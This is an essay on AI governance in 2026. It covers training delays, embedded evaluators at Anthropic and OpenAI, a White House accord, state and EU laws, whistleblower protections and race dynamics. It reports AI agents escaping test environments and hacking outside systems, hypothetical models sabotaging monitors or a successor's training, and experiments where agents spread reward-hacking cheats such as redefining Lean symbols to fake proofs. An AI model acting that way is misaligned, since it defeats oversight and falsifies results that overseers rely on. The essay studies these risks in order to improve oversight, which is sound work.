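Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares may have risen for other reasons, but the rise gives no sign that investors expected the delay to cost the company much.

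Critics think the steps are far too small. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for a longer one, but wants much more. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two he hopes for. By their figures, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days if the delay grew in proportion to the wait. The wait would probably have to be longer, because in their results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. Westover's suggestion of six months is close to this, much closer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

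Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the steps. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because recruits and customers prefer them. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far from adequate, so persuading others to match them doesn't justify speeding up the field.

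Häggström objects that Amodei wants a law making every company wait 60 to 90 days but won't adopt that wait unilaterally. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and he wants Anthropic to stop. Amodei answers that if Anthropic held back, companies that had promised less would soon have the most powerful models, which depends on rivals being close behind.

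## Who can check AI companies and hold them to their commitments?

Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Customers can't tell from the company's products whether it keeps that promise. An outsider who wanted to check would need *information* about which models Anthropic's researchers were using, and enough *technical skill* to tell a capabilities experiment from a safety one. They would also need enough *independence* to report a breach without losing money or friends, and the *power* to stop the work, since Anthropic could otherwise continue it despite their report.

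### Outsiders inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage while the company is still using it in-house, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and testers can't learn about those from the model alone. The Hugging Face break-in happened well before release, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it.

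An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with access to an AI company much like an employee's. Amodei promised in September 2026 to invite embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and the company announced on 15 October that METR had started. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

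METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models began before this arrangement and is the best guide to how the arrangement might work. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, scores for unreleased models and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it expected, and METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

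Anthropic said it made heavy redactions because the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and which conclusions they affected, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about it. Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR assessed the danger of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Evaluators with access to more confidential evidence will probably have to withhold more from their published reports.

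The study also came nearly four months late. METR published its doubts about the July models and Anthropic's early-warning threshold on 5 November, and Anthropic had kept developing newer models in the meantime.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it acknowledges using "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this is far from enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few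 people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR deserves credit for being open about its conflicts of interest, but evaluators can feel pressure even when nobody pays them. The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for example, worried about putting off other companies.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot that the company announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors:

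- *Apollo Research* will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls, and ask whether OpenAI would notice.
- *METR* will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run.
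- *Transluce*, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- *Goodfire* studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

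Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will be able to study at least one of these models, including its raw chain of thought, and will put the results in its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. Under these terms, Transluce could have warned the committee, but not the public, about that model.

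*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, and no record of it survived, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined.

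Companies have secrets worth protecting. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described negotiations in which both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But information can be both secret and important for safety. For example, an evaluator who explains why a training method is dangerous may also reveal why it works.

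Even with full access, evaluators need something definite to check. A bank auditor can compare a bank's capital with the amount the rules require, but no such number exists for the risk of losing control of an AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and other scientists could judge the evaluators' work, though redactions like Anthropic's make all of this harder.

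### Are evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks the comparison fails because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he says the better comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

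Karpf is right that METR lacks the powers of American bank regulators, who can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its managers and, in the end, close it. The Enron comparison is less exact, since Enron paid Andersen tens of millions of dollars a year and METR takes no money from Anthropic. Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, which works because the regulator can act on a secret report. METR publishes its findings and has no other way to put pressure on a company, so every redaction reduces its influence.

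Legal power doesn't guarantee good supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems. An examiner at an AI company might hesitate even longer, because halting a training run by mistake could cost the company a lot of money and the evidence of danger would usually be open to dispute.

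### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and to keep it from breaking into other systems.
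2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, though antitrust law may limit what they can agree on. The accord creates no new legal requirements and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

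OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If it does, a company can satisfy the requirement for an outside evaluator by giving a few assessors limited access for a few weeks or months.

Of the people involved, only the directors could order a company to stop. OpenAI's committee has been able to delay releases since 2024. But directors depend on what staff and executives tell them. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, which may have made others less willing to speak up.

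### What the law requires

Three American states and the European Union have gone further than the accord by passing binding rules. The dates and duties below for the states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
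| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, test models, report serious incidents |

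The state laws mainly produce information, by requiring companies to write down how they manage danger and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, which should make it harder for a company to drop evaluators who become inconvenient. But an audit can only be as good as the standard the auditor uses, and Cotra's worry about vague claims applies here too.

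The fines are small, and bad publicity would probably hurt developers more. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California can fine up to $1 million for each violation. New York's rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest of them.

European fines are much larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in Europe, so it comes closest to having all four things an overseer needs.

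The European Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over the agents that escaped from test environments. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the strongest existing law doesn't apply to the stage of development at which the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

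The state laws may not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a federal proposal, not yet enacted, that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator.

### Who could stop a dangerous training run?

| Arrangement | Information | Skill | Independence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad, but Anthropic can refuse requests | High, with only six people | No payment, but Anthropic can end the access | None |
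| Assessors at OpenAI | Limited to agreed topics | High | OpenAI chose all four | None |
| White House accord | Each company decides | Depends on the auditor | Each company chooses its auditor | Only the company's own directors |
| State laws | Published frameworks and incident reports | Little tested so far | Good | None over training |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate models | Little tested so far | Good | Can restrict sales in Europe |

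Suppose METR found that a model still in training at Anthropic had been sabotaging its monitors. METR could warn the company and publish its conclusion, though perhaps not the evidence. Anthropic might have to report the incident to California within 15 days. The European Commission could later keep the finished model off the European market, but that would matter less if Anthropic meant to use it only for research. Anthropic would decide whether to halt the training, because none of these arrangements gives an outsider the authority to order a halt or to stop researchers from using the model during an investigation.

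An overseer matters most when a company disagrees about the danger, or agrees but fears that a rival will overtake it. Anthropic might well stop voluntarily, since Amodei has already delayed a training run without an incident to prompt him.

### Two directions for federal law

Congress could give somebody that authority. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without people, and give the government a way to pace the frontier. Making evaluators compulsory would address one of Gyges's complaints, that a company can send them home. The speed limit amounts to his waiting period, and pacing would rely on his capability thresholds. With both in force, an outsider could stop work that a company wanted to continue.

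Karpf had already objected in September that nobody can rely on the AI industry to rein itself in. He thinks the regulations Anthropic supports all happen to give Anthropic an advantage. Since a rule burdens least the companies that already follow it, his suspicion is a good reason to read any bill closely, but not to reject a rule that would work. Karpf's other test, whether a rule carries serious penalties, is more useful. Congress should also ask who would choose the evaluators.

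Karpf would rather make AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforce the rules so strictly that companies slow themselves down. Courts could then punish harm without anyone first defining a safe model. But liability works best for harms that a company can survive and pay for. A company can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the risk of bankruptcy would do little to deter executives who weren't already deterred by the risk of dying.

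Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Officials enforcing a ban would have to decide which systems it covered, rather than whether a company's safety case was convincing. Critics think the bill covers far too much. In November, the magazine *Reason* ran the headline *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Legislators could shorten the list of traits, but a shorter list would let developers get closer to superintelligence before the law stopped them.

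In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That brings him closer to Amodei, who wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. They would still have to agree on where a ban would start, because AI already writes much of the code used to build its successors. Trump, who has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, would then have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

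## What kind of research culture would keep safety work honest?

When a new model passes an alignment test 97 times out of 100, a researcher has to decide whether to spend a week on the three failures, whether to mention them in the published report, and whether to object if her manager wants to go ahead anyway. Laws on safety frameworks and audits leave most of these choices to her. Her company profits from speed, and what happened to the last colleague who raised a problem will probably influence her more than the rules do.

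Nick Bostrom has pointed out that developers can deceive themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its capabilities. A team that overrates a model's programming finds out when the code fails, but it may not discover that it overrated the model's safety until after an accident. He therefore expected outside criticism to help safety work more than capabilities work. But outsiders can only criticise work they can see, so the benefit depends heavily on what developers publish.

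### How much should developers publish?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered each kind of information separately. He thought developers should share safety methods, and he generally welcomed openness about their goals and governance. He was much more wary of publishing algorithms and code, because this brings competing developers closer together and leaves the leader less time for safety work.

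Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, which Bostrom counted in its favour. But a developer could publish freely while advanced AI is far off and become secretive when it is close. If others know this, they can't take the developer's early openness as a guarantee that it will share the benefits later.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further and describes a deal between the US and China under which the public could see nearly all the code and results of frontier AI research, and outsiders could buy computing time to run their own experiments. The main exception would be each model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it, and could strip out its safeguards.

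The project expects openness to weaken the race, since a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals can read the next day, whereas Bostrom expected openness to tighten it. They disagree partly because Bostrom was considering developers who can go as fast as they like, while the project's deal also limits how fast developers can go. Publishing training methods therefore looks much safer once such a limit exists.

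Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's spring report on four AI companies, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that full transparency "sounds really nice". METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material, and when others saw it, they raised considerations the first group had missed. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Cotra still thinks full transparency is a great deal to ask, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the US would lose much of its lead over China.

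Secrecy may protect less than its defenders hope. The project guesses that about two-thirds of new algorithms would leak to covert projects under its plan. Even if auditors released only redacted reports, it guesses that nearly half would still leak, because researchers carry ideas in their heads. Reducing the share to 14% would require researchers to live and work in sealed data centres. These are rough guesses by people who say they aren't security experts. The plan also depends on protecting the weights, and Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, lists whether anyone can prevent their theft as a question for further research.

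Publishing safety research can also enable misuse, because a paper on how hackers got around a model's safeguards is useful to other hackers. Software security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and AI researchers could do the same when a fix is possible.

| Information | Bostrom | AI Futures Project | People most worried about theft and misuse |
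|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and known dangers | Publish | Publish | Publish, without details that help attackers |
| Goals and governance | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed effects | Publish | Full results for governments and evaluators, a summary for the public |
| Algorithms and training code | Publish early, perhaps not near the end | Publish at once | Keep secret |
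| Model weights | No separate view | Keep secret | Keep secret |

Total openness could also make researchers less honest in one respect. The project admits that a company might avoid tests that could embarrass it if it couldn't keep the results private. Publication rules would then need to be paired with rules on which tests a company must run.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

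OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but hasn't made the details public. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in an open letter of 8 October by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

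- Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he worked on it.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
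- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them, and that he believed senior people supported the work. He thinks OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also deny leaking information about the design of GPT-6 Astra to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests, since Wang agrees that she opened the email, and Korbak's defence is that he followed the policies at the time. An independent reviewer with the written policies and the messages could probably settle much of the dispute. Until then, OpenAI's remaining staff don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, so they may tell outsiders less than even OpenAI would want. Korbak and colleagues asked the company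 to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help regardless of who is right. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR. It didn't, but METR's access in the November pilot is much narrower than Sam Altman had promised.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers who had worked on safety, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left that year, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) found that about half of the company's safety staff had left by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left, told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. Former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, but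 a few personal quarrels are unlikely to explain so many departures.

### What whistleblower laws cover

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

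California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the gravest risks, if they have good reason to believe their company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

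But SB 53 covers only warnings to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on them. The law doesn't protect an engineer who tells METR that a company has given it incomplete records. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had refused METR or Redwood Research any information they requested about the agents' behaviour, and employees are often the only people who can check a company's answer to such a question. The law also does little about less obvious penalties, such as leaving someone off the next important project.

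### Learning from near misses

A safety culture that depends on whistleblowers is already in trouble. Aviation relies much more on routine reports of small failures. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

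The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American flying, set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has now received more than two million reports.

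Denmark's experience shows how much protection from punishment matters. In 2001 its parliament made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, but also confidential and largely free of penalties. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic service, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase presumably came from controllers reporting events they would previously have kept to themselves.

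In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island, where operators made much the same mistake in 1979. American nuclear companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one plant to inspect another and circulates what they learn. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the institute worked largely because one more accident could have closed every plant, so good operators had a strong reason to press the bad ones. It still didn't prevent every serious failure. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

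AI companies have some of these advantages. A disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them. Their agents also leave detailed records, so a company can find near misses that nobody reported, as Anthropic did when it searched its own tests after the Hugging Face break-in.

AI also lacks other conditions that help incident reporting work in aviation. No neutral body like NASA collects reports from AI companies. State laws require companies to report only serious incidents, and the reports go to governments that can also fine them. Air traffic controllers know how far apart two planes should be, but there is no agreed measure of how close an AI agent came to causing a catastrophe. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect, which is rarely a concern in reports of pilot error.

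Public incident lists can't fill the gap because they depend on what has already come out. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor includes *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news story about OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team that monitored catastrophic risks and give its duties to other groups. The decision may be worrying, but it is neither an accident nor a near miss, and engineers can learn little from it.

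### When AI agents do the research

Reporting systems depend on somebody wanting to report. As AI agents take over more safety research, they will often be the first to see another agent cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group that attacked Hugging Face. It is also unclear how much those agents led one another to cheat, because the ones that found the hidden message board may already have been looking for a way to do so.

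An experimenter can separate the two explanations by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code that merely satisfied the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. Many agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

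Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. The table shows what changed when they worked with others.

| Agents who... | Cheated | Compared with agents who... | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Saw only honest work | 4% |
| Saw an accepted cheat and a warning about it | 82% | Saw an unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| Started a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | Started a new problem after seeing an empty record | 32% |
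| Started a new problem with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | Started with the notes of an agent that had seen an empty record | 32% |
| Had a cheating neighbour in a network of 256 | 44% | Had no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Vaid thinks the "accepted" label works as permission. Just telling lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. But other agents can also learn a working method from a cheat, so catching it isn't enough to prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

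These results don't apply equally to every model. Four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The network figures are weaker evidence of contagion than the label experiments, because some problems may have been easier to cheat on. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

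Researchers at Google DeepMind saw something similar in work closer to real research. They had 100 agents prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language. According to The Next Web's article *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make an unproved statement trivially true. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick. They "solved" the last 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

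If one agent games a flawed alignment test and the company accepts the result, other agents that have read the same record may copy the method and appear to confirm the result, even though their findings aren't independent. Safety research is more exposed to this problem than mathematics, where a person can at least repair the checker and run it again, because nobody has a reliable checker for whether a model is aligned.

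Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings arrive before acceptance. Letting honest agents reverse an acceptance should help too, although a note saying that an audit had reversed one cut copying only from 96% to 68%. The notes experiment suggests that giving each new problem to a fresh agent would be another easy precaution. Companies could also keep some teams of agents away from the shared record and compare their results with the other teams'.

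### Replication, money and new people

The best check on research, whether done by people or agents, is for an outside team to repeat it. In 2015, 270 researchers published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. AI safety has had no test on that scale. Its experiments are also hard to repeat, because companies withdraw old models and keep many details of their tests secret. Vaid plans to release the data and code when a journal publishes the work, but other researchers will also need the same models. An archive that gave approved researchers secure access to retired models would help.

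METR protects its independence by refusing company money, but it then has to rely on donors, and a field with few donors may neglect questions they don't care about. People who think the danger is exaggerated, or that a favourite safety method is useless, should also be able to get grants. One solution comes from aviation, where the FAA pays for the reporting system but NASA controls the reports. A government could similarly charge AI companies a levy and let a body the companies don't appoint decide how to spend it.

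The field also has to keep training people who can tell when an AI is wrong. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis found that errors in manual flying had increased. Safety researchers could lose skills in the same way if AI agents run all the experiments beginners used to learn from. Students could practise by repeating published studies, which would also supply some of the missing replications.

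New people also matter because they may do influential work that a field's leaders discourage, perhaps without meaning to. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), found that after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8% more in those scientists' fields. The new papers were unusually likely to become influential. AI safety is still a small field in which many leading researchers know one another and have worked for the same few organisations. Its funders could set aside some grants for people who have never worked with any of these researchers.

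## Could rival companies and countries agree to go slowly?

A company with honest researchers and strict overseers may still go faster than it thinks safe because it fears a rival will overtake it. Governments have the same fear. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why two rivals may race when both would rather go slowly.

### The race as a game

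Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are made up, higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both rather slow together than race together. But A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used to describe the AI companies' position.

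*Verification*, meaning checking whether parties are keeping an agreement, can change the outcome. Suppose B has a probability q of catching A before cheating gives A a decisive lead, and would then race too. A can expect 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, from cheating and 3 from keeping the agreement, so A does better by keeping it if q is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss a lot of cheating, as long as they catch enough of it in time.

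Repeated dealings can also sustain an agreement. If B responds to any cheating by racing in every later round, A gains 1 point once and loses 2 in each round after that. Here, A gains nothing overall by cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But this reasoning fails if a single round could decide the race for good, as many people expect of superintelligence.

The third possibility is a shared fear of disaster. Suppose that if either side races, both lose a further L points because of the danger. If L is above 1, A no longer wants to race against a rival who has slowed down. A still wants to race against a rival who is racing, since the danger is there either way. A should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 1/L, which is one in two if L is 2 and one in five if L is 5. Fear alone doesn't stop the race, but it means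 verification doesn't have to build as much trust.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Leaders of the AI companies have said publicly that they want to slow down together. Sam Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need for a joint slowdown with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks weak if the only evidence is public statements, because rivals can hold the same opinion without making a deal. American courts also generally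 protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

A private pact to delay training would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court told it to take that argument to Congress.

Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have some reason for caution, because companies allowed to discuss delays in private could also discuss prices or ways to keep out start-ups.

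Altman is probably right about sharing test methods, which seldom restricts competition. Amodei has the better case when companies promise one another delays and disclose how they use their chips. Regulators can say in advance that they won't prosecute, but that wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, from suing. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement.

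### Washington and Beijing

No American law binds Chinese companies. Scott Bessent said the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", Axios reported. He assumes that there is almost no chance of Chinese restraint and that losing would be worse than almost everything else, and anyone who accepts both assumptions should favor racing.

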